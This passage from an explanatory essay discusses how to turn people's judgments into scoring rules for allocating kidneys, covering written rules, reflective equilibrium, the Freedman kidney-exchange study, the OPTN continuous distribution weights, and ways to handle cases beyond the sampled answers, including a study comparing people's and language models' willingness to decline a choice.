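An analyst can also ask people to write the scoring rule, as the researchers did in the food-donation project, where participants could include exceptions and constraints. A written rule can cover cases that nobody has compared. For example, the invented judge who caps the points for waiting could write "0.4 points per year of waiting, up to 10 years" without answering any questions about longer waits.

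Written rules can also capture things that the fitted model misses. The fitted models in that project predicted more answers on average, but two volunteers' own rules did better than the models fitted to their answers. One volunteer's rule predicted 80 per cent of the new answers, compared with 56 per cent for the model, and the other's predicted 88 per cent, compared with 68 per cent. However, these tests didn't cover cases beyond the sampled ranges.

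Analysts need to check how exceptions combine with the rest of a rule. Suppose a judge adds that if two patients' expected gains differ by more than 15 life-years, the patient who would gain more always comes first. In the earlier example, D had waited 10 years and would gain 2 life-years, while E had not waited and would gain 20. Another patient, J, has waited 5 years and would gain 11. Their scores of 4.4 for D, 4.2 for J and 4.0 for E put D before J and J before E. But D's and E's gains differ by 18 life-years, so the exception puts E before D, and the hospital has no consistent ranking. A cap on waiting points can't cause this problem, because every patient still has a single score.

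Stated principles are also usually too general to settle a case, and they often conflict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists several that bioethicists apply to scarce medical resources: maximise benefit, treat people equally, consider people's usefulness to others, and give priority to the worst off. Maximising benefit favours B, who would gain 19 more life-years than A. Giving priority to the worst off might favour A, if 25 years of waiting have left A worse off. Equal treatment might require a lottery. None of these principles determines how many points the eleventh year of waiting should add.

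People may also endorse a rule in general and reject its result in a particular case. Several participants in the food-donation project found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations. One said that writing a scoring rule felt "robotic", while another found it easier because it removed the emotion. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules led people to think more abstractly. Thinking abstractly might help someone set aside a bias, but it might also make them forget what a long wait is like for a patient.

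A principle can itself be an extrapolation. Someone who says "waiting should always count" may be thinking only of ordinary waits, not one of 25 years. If the analyst applies those words to every possible wait, the person may have agreed only to the words and not to how the model treats very long waits.

### Letting rules and cases correct each other

These objections are serious if the analyst treats the first rule a person writes as final. The philosopher John Rawls proposed an alternative, which he called reflective equilibrium. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes it as a process in which people adjust their considered judgments, general principles and background theories to one another, without deducing everything from a single rule.

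The food-donation project followed this idea. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones when answering the comparisons. Writing a rule exposed this inconsistency, and the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter. A new set of comparisons then let the volunteer test whether this principle held up in different situations.

The same process could help the invented judge with the 10-year cap. Suppose the judge can't accept that a 40-year wait counts no more than a 10-year one, and decides that years after the tenth should count, but at a lower constant rate of r points each. Two concrete judgments can then narrow down r:

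- The judge still thinks that B should come before A. A's score is now 4 + 15r + 0.2 and B's is 6, so r must be below 0.12.
- The judge thinks that a patient who has waited 40 years should come before one who has waited 10 but would gain 10 more life-years. The extra 30 years must therefore be worth more than 2 points, so r must be above about 0.067.

A rate of 0.1 satisfies both. The principle supplied the shape of the curve, and the cases supplied the rate. Asking the judge about another pair of patients can test the result. Suppose one has waited 20 years, and the other has waited 10 but would gain 5 more life-years. At 0.1 points per year of waiting, they should tie. If the judge strongly favours either patient, the rate or the assumed shape is wrong.

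This method still requires new judgments about long waits, but fewer of them, because the judge's principle narrows the possible curves to a family with one unknown rate. The benefit disappears if the principle is wrong, for instance if the judge would give more weight to years after the thirtieth.

Reflective equilibrium also doesn't determine whether people should revise the rule or the judgment when the two conflict. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) stresses that the method offers no algorithm for moral decisions. Someone who sees the rule first may change their later judgments to fit it, while someone who starts with cases may write a rule that only restates their judgments about those cases. An analyst could randomly assign people to start with one or the other. If the two groups settle on different rates for years after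 the tenth, the order has influenced the rule, and the analyst shouldn't present either rate as what people believed all along.

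## How can a fitted rule be used where the judgments run out?

People's judgments won't cover every patient a hospital meets, however many principles people state. For a patient they don't cover, how much a wrong weight matters depends on what the weights are used for. In one kidney study, the weights only broke ties, and their exact values made almost no difference.

Freedman and colleagues published the study in 2018 and extended it in 2020. They asked 100 people online which attributes ought to count when patients compete for a kidney, kept the three most popular kinds, and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight profiles, which form 28 pairs, and another 289 people judged every pair. A Bradley-Terry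 fit gave each profile its own score, from 1 for the young, healthy light drinker down to 0.003 for the old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission.

The program that arranged donor swaps first found the largest number of patients who could receive a kidney. It then chose the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reached this number. The scores could therefore change which patients were matched in a given round, but not how many.

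The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The program matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs with or without the scores. When it used the scores, it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one, whereas every profile had roughly the same chance of being matched without them.

Almost all of this change occurred among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Easier pairs were matched at about the same high rate either way.

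The researchers then kept the profiles in the same order but replaced their fitted scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom. The results barely changed, which is good evidence that they depended on the order of the profiles rather than the gaps between their scores, at least in these simulations.

The gaps between scores could in principle change which solution is chosen. Suppose one solution includes the top and bottom profiles, and another includes the second and third. The first solution ranks higher under the fitted scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second ranks higher under the evenly spaced scores (1.997 to 1.993). Such choices evidently had little effect on the simulated totals.

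### Why the result doesn't cover a score that ranks alone

The tie-breaking program never had to score an unfamiliar patient, because people had judged every pair of the eight profiles on its list. Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange would need more than two values for each attribute. Ten ages, six levels of drinking and five states of health would make 300 profiles and 44,850 pairs. Nobody would judge them all, so an analyst would have to score most profiles from their features.

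Once a score depends on features, the exact weights decide the order. In the invented example, D has waited 10 years and would gain 2 life-years, while E has not waited and would gain 20. With 0.4 points per year of waiting and 0.2 per life-year, D leads by 4.4 to 4.0. Lowering the weight on waiting by 15 per cent, to 0.34, would put E ahead by 4.0 to 3.8. An estimate from 50 answers can easily be off by that much.

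A tie-breaking rule also limits the damage from a bad score, because it can't reduce the number of transplants in a round. A hospital that ranks patients for a single kidney doesn't have this protection. Freedman and colleagues declined to use their scores to choose between, for example, two patients with one profile and three with another, because they had never asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

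### A score built from weights and rating scales

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes organ allocation policy in the United States, currently sorts candidates for kidneys from deceased donors into classes. Everyone in a higher class comes before everyone in a lower one. The United States has been designing a new system, called continuous distribution, that would rank candidates by a single composite score.

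To help set the weights, the network invited people to compare attributes online between January and March 2022. Of the 431 people who took part, 65 per cent were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were patients and 1 per cent were members of the general public or others (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*).

Participants compared eight attributes two at a time, with each attribute presented as a short description of a candidate, such as one who lives very near the donor hospital. They said which attribute should matter more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). A method called the analytic hierarchy process turned these ratings into weights.

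Medical urgency, meaning no access to dialysis, ranked highest, and living nearby ranked lowest. A long wait beat only two of the seven other attributes, living nearby and the priority given to people who need a kidney after a liver transplant. But the exercise described a long wait only as "10-15 years", so it doesn't show how much an eleventh or twenty-fifth year of waiting should add.

A rating scale has to supply that information. It converts a candidate's raw value into a share of the available points, and the weight fixes how much the full share is worth:

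composite score = sum over all attributes of (weight × rating)

*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes ten rating scales and four sets of weights that the network's kidney committee had considered. The next table shows some of the scales, with weights from the first set.

| Attribute | Weight | Rating scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antibodies that rule out most donors | 0.400 | A curve that rises steeply for the hardest candidates to match |
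| Candidate is a child | 0.100 | All or nothing |
| Medical urgency | 0.096 | All or nothing |
| Distance from the donor hospital | 0.079 | 100% up to 50 nautical miles, 85% at 250, 25% at 500, 0% at 5,181 |
| Waiting time | 0.039 | 10% per year, with no upper limit |
| Match on one group of tissue markers | 0.010 | 100%, 70% or 0% for zero, one or two mismatches |

The two parts are easy to confuse because a change in one can have the same effect as a change in the other. If a candidate needed to wait 20 years for a full rating instead of 10, each year would count half as much, just as if the committee had halved the weight. An exercise that describes a wait as 10 to 15 years leaves the range the weight covers unclear, because 10 years is rated 100 per cent on the scale and 15 years is rated 150.

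### What a ceiling prevents

If a rating can't exceed 100 per cent, its attribute can't add more to a score than its weight. Living next to the donor hospital adds at most 0.079, so it can never by itself outweigh medical urgency at 0.096. Knowing this doesn't require foreseeing every combination of distance and urgency. Several attributes together can still outweigh urgency.

Waiting time is the only attribute in Temple's account without a ceiling. With the weights in the table, each year of waiting adds 0.0039 to the composite score, and after about 24.6 years the wait counts for more than medical urgency. With the fourth set of weights, where waiting has a weight of 0.051, it does so after about 18.8 years. The 2022 exercise did not test waits this long against urgency. Its participants preferred the urgent candidate to one who had waited 10 to 15 years, and the composite score also ranks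 the urgent candidate higher.

The committee left out the ceiling on purpose because it considered this fairest to people who had waited a very long time because of trouble getting access to a transplant. It also knew that 90 per cent of candidates had waited less than 10 years. Its choice resembles the linear model's extrapolation, but the committee gave a reason that others can examine, and adding a ceiling at 10 years would have taken a single, easily understood amendment.

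The committee used the exercise to set initial weights in 2022. It then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who searched for weights that would meet goals including fewer deaths on the waiting list and no fewer transplants for children than under current policy. The weights in the table therefore aren't a record of people's preferences.

This approach uses predicted consequences where people's judgments are missing. In simulations, for example, an earlier scale for patients with many antibodies reduced access for those hardest to match, and the committee replaced it. But simulations can also predict consequences poorly. When analysts tested nine versions of a simulator that modeled hospitals' decisions to accept or refuse kidneys, none reliably reproduced how long kidneys spend in cold storage.

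Some disagreements are about the form of the score more than its weights. Several participants in the 2022 exercise wrote that distance should matter more for kidneys of lower expected quality, which are damaged more by a long journey. The committee has modelled "donor modifiers", which raise the weight on distance for these kidneys.

It has also discussed offering hard-to-place kidneys first to patients who have waited *less*, because years of dialysis may make a patient less suited to them. If it adopted this policy, a longer wait would improve a patient's chances of getting some kidneys but reduce the same patient's chances of getting a hard-to-place one. A rule that waiting must never count against anyone would forbid this policy.

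### Where the American plan stands in 2026

The kidney score is not in use. A federal directive paused all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025, according to that month's minutes (OPTN, 2025), and the kidney project was still paused in November (OPTN, 2025). The government wanted the network to deal first with allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the ranked list. Some committee members were disappointed, and one argued that both efforts could continue together.

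In March 2026, the group working on out-of-sequence allocation was moving on from its assessment of the problem (OPTN, 2026). Reports on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ were still in development in June (OPTN, 2026), so the condition for restarting work on the kidney score had probably not been met by then.

The network already uses continuous distribution for lungs, and the weights are in dispute. In February, OPTN (2026) was implementing an emergency change to the lung policy. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to moving points towards efficient travel and away from blood type and short stature. It cited modelling that predicted more deaths among patients waiting for lungs, especially those hardest to match. A published score at least lets an outside group identify the points it objects to.

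### Stopping at the edge of the answers

An analyst who has only a fitted linear model can still limit its extrapolation, most simply by clipping each feature to its sampled range before calculating the score. In the invented example, nobody judged a wait of more than 10 years, so clipping changes 25 years to 10. For the earlier pair with waits of 25 and 5 years, this lowers the predicted chance of choosing the longer wait from 98.5 to 14 per cent.

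This is the same result as for the judge with the 10-year cap. But the cap reflects that judge's values, whereas the analyst clips only because there is no evidence beyond 10 years, and would clip even for a judge who would have wanted every year to count. A program that clips should flag each patient it clips, so that the hospital doesn't mistake a limit of the questionnaire for a moral view. If nearly every patient has a flag, the questionnaire covered too narrow a range.

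Clipping does nothing about combinations. D and E are each within the sampled ranges, so clipping leaves their scores unchanged, although nobody judged two patients who differed so much. An analyst might try to clip the differences as well. Suppose no question paired patients whose waits differed by more than 4 years or whose gains differed by more than 5 life-years, and the program treats larger differences as equal to those limits. Then consider three patients:

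| Invented patient | Years waiting | Life-years gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 4 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 10 |
| R | 0 | 15 |

Q beats P by 0.2 points, and R beats Q by 0.2. But P and R differ by 10 life-years, which the program counts as 5, so P beats R by 0.6 and the three patients have no consistent ranking. Clipping each patient's features avoids this, because each patient still has one score.

### Asking where plausible models disagree

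Clipping accepts that the answers run out, whereas active elicitation tries to extend them by asking about cases on which plausible models differ. (A Gaussian process can also point to such cases, since its uncertainty grows away from the data.)

Suppose the analyst considers the linear model and the 10-year cap equally likely, and asks the person to choose between the invented pair of patients, who have waited 25 and 5 years. The probability of the linear model falls from 50 to under 2 per cent if the person chooses the patient who has waited 5 years, and rises to 87 per cent if they choose the one who has waited 25.

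The best question depends on which models the analyst wants to tell apart. The same pair barely separates the cap from the logarithmic curve, since the predicted chance of choosing the longer wait is 14 per cent under the cap and 21 per cent under the curve. A better question for separating these two compares waits of 40 and 10 years when both patients would gain the same number of life-years. The predicted chance of choosing the longer wait is then 50 per cent under the cap, 90 per cent under the logarithmic curve and almost 100 per cent under the linear model.

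This dependence is also the method's main weakness. A program limited to linear models will choose questions that help estimate an exchange rate, and may never test whether the rate is constant. It will also tend to choose pairs of patients with nearly equal scores, which people judge least consistently.

In 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues found that actively chosen questions could do no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse, when judges' preferences were unstable or noisy, or didn't fit the assumed kind of model. Active selection worked better when these problems were mild. An analyst can reduce the risk by mixing in some random questions, which may reveal a pattern that none of the candidate models allows for.

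### Ranking only what the answers settle

The analyst can also keep every set of weights that agrees with the answers, and rank one patient above another only when every set ranks them that way. The ranking then can't depend on an arbitrary choice among weights that fit equally well.

With two features, the calculation needs only the exchange rate between them. Suppose a judge always answers consistently and scores patients linearly, with positive weights on both features. The judge prefers one extra year of waiting to 1 extra life-year, but prefers 3 extra life-years to one extra year of waiting. A year of waiting is therefore worth between 1 and 3 life-years. For any two patients, the analyst divides the difference in life-years by the difference in waiting to find the rate at which they would tie. At any higher rate, the patient who has waited longer comes first.

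| First patient | Second patient | Rate at which they tie | Result for all rates from 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 years waiting, 4 life-years | 6 years waiting, 5 life-years | 0.33 | First patient |
| 9 years, 4 life-years | 2 years, 10 life-years | 0.86 | First patient |
| 6 years, 5 life-years | 2 years, 10 life-years | 1.25 | Unsettled |
| 10 years, 2 life-years | 0 years, 20 life-years | 1.80 | Unsettled |
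| 25 years, 1 life-year | 5 years, 20 life-years | 0.95 | First patient |

The robust method leaves the third and fourth pairs unranked, whereas an ordinary fit would have picked one rate and ranked all five. It also produces no cycles, because if every rate ranks patient A above B and B above C, every rate also ranks A above C.

One more answer can settle some of the open pairs. If the judge also prefers a year of waiting to 1.5 life-years, the rate must be above 1.5, and the patient who has waited 6 years ranks first in the third pair. The fourth pair, D and E, stays open.

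In the last row, every linear model that fits the answers puts the 25-year wait first, so the method reports agreement. But the judge with the 10-year cap would usually choose the other patient. The method misses this because it compares only linear models, so agreement among their weights is only as reliable as the assumption that the score is linear.

The remedy is to consider different curves as well as different weights. If the analyst allows any curve that follows the line up to 10 years, never falls, and never rises faster than before, the ranking of the last pair becomes unsettled, but some pairs with long waits remain settled. Suppose one patient has waited 25 years and would gain 12 life-years, and another has waited 5 years and would gain 15. Even if waiting counts for nothing after the tenth year, the first patient has five more years that count. Those years are worth at least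 5 life-years, which is more than the second patient's advantage of 3. The first patient therefore ranks higher on every curve the analyst allows, even though nobody judged a 25-year wait.

Noise causes a different problem, because one mistaken answer can rule out the true exchange rate. The judge in the running example has a true rate of 2 and chooses 10 extra years of waiting over 10 extra life-years 88 per cent of the time. The other 12 per cent of answers would put the rate below 1. Asking five times and taking the majority would cut the chance of this error to about 1.4 per cent if the answers were independent. People may remember a repeated question, so the analyst should spread the repeats over several sessions. The alternative is to discard only the weights that the answers make very unlikely, which leaves more pairs unsettled.

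More precise answers leave fewer pairs unsettled. If waits are spread evenly from 0 to 10 years, and gains are spread evenly and independently from 1 to 20 life-years, answers that put the exchange rate between 1 and 3 leave about 17 per cent of random pairs unsettled. Narrowing the range to between 1.8 and 2.2 reduces that to about 3 per cent. The share will be higher among the leading candidates for a kidney, because their scores are closer together.

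### What people do when they may decline to choose

Someone has to decide the unsettled cases, and people may not have a definite view on them. Most of the studies so far made participants pick one of the two patients, so we can't tell from the answers whether a person thought the claims were equal or didn't know.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examines what happens when people are allowed to decline to choose. It uses 14 comparisons between patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents, and sets people's choices beside those of language models released in 2024 and 2025. When participants had to choose a patient, 17 per cent of their answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent.

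In a second version, participants could also choose to flip a coin. People used this option in nearly all the comparisons and at fairly similar rates, while the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people did. It made little difference for most models when the option was reworded to say that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the patients were too similar, or that more information was needed. Newer models may behave differently.

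People chose to flip a coin at fairly even rates across the comparisons, which matters if indecision is to be used as a signal. If people were undecided mainly when the two claims were closely balanced, their coin flips would cluster in a few comparisons. The fairly even rates suggest that some participants were reluctant to choose between patients at all, or had reasons that the three features don't capture.

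A hospital would need to know why people decline to choose between patients. A lottery is a reasonable response if they think the patients have equal claims, but a poor one if they wanted to know more about the patients. The study's four wordings could serve as answer options so that people can give their reason.

Models can learn to express indecision without learning which cases people are undecided about. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller language models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, including their coin flips, and tested them on another ten answers per person. Before this training none of the models expressed indecision, and afterwards all of them did fairly often. But more than 60 per cent of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice, and they gave a definite answer in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person was undecided.

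The best of these models predicted 77 per cent of answers when people had to choose and 66 per cent when they could flip a coin. A simple decision tree did about as well, with 78 and 64 per cent. A hospital that used such a model to decide which cases need human attention would refer many cases that people found clear and miss many that they found hard. The robust method identifies unsettled cases from gaps in the answers, so it doesn't have to predict when a person would hesitate, but it can't detect hesitation over a pair it treats as settled.

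### Handing the remaining cases to people

A program that can't determine a ranking can give a person a short list to choose from, much as the food charity's dispatcher can choose from the organisations its software recommends. The list would leave out a patient only if some other patient ranks higher under every plausible model. If one patient ranks above everyone else under every plausible model, the program doesn't need a person to choose, even if the order of the remaining patients is uncertain.

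Human discretion needs rules as well. Allocation out of sequence also lets people depart from a ranking, and the federal government considered the practice serious enough to halt other reforms. The government directed the network to find the organisations that often allocate out of sequence and to clarify when the network's rules allow it.

The planned kidney score would handle one kind of exception more formally. Patients who have lost or are about to lose access to dialysis would get points for medical urgency, and a review board would check each case. Other patients whose cases might be urgent could apply to the board for an exception. Several participants in the 2022 exercise had asked for such a process for patients with no access to dialysis.

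The hospital could set similar conditions in advance for a model fitted to people's judgments. It might refer a case to reviewers whenever a leading candidate has a value outside the sampled range or the plausible models rank different candidates first. The reviewers should see the patients' details before any score, and write down what they decided and why.

Each decision the reviewers make is also a new judgment about a case the model couldn't settle, so the analyst can use it to narrow the plausible weights or curves. But if the reviewers saw the model's score first, their decisions may partly reflect that score, and adding them to the data would make the model's extrapolation look better supported than it is.
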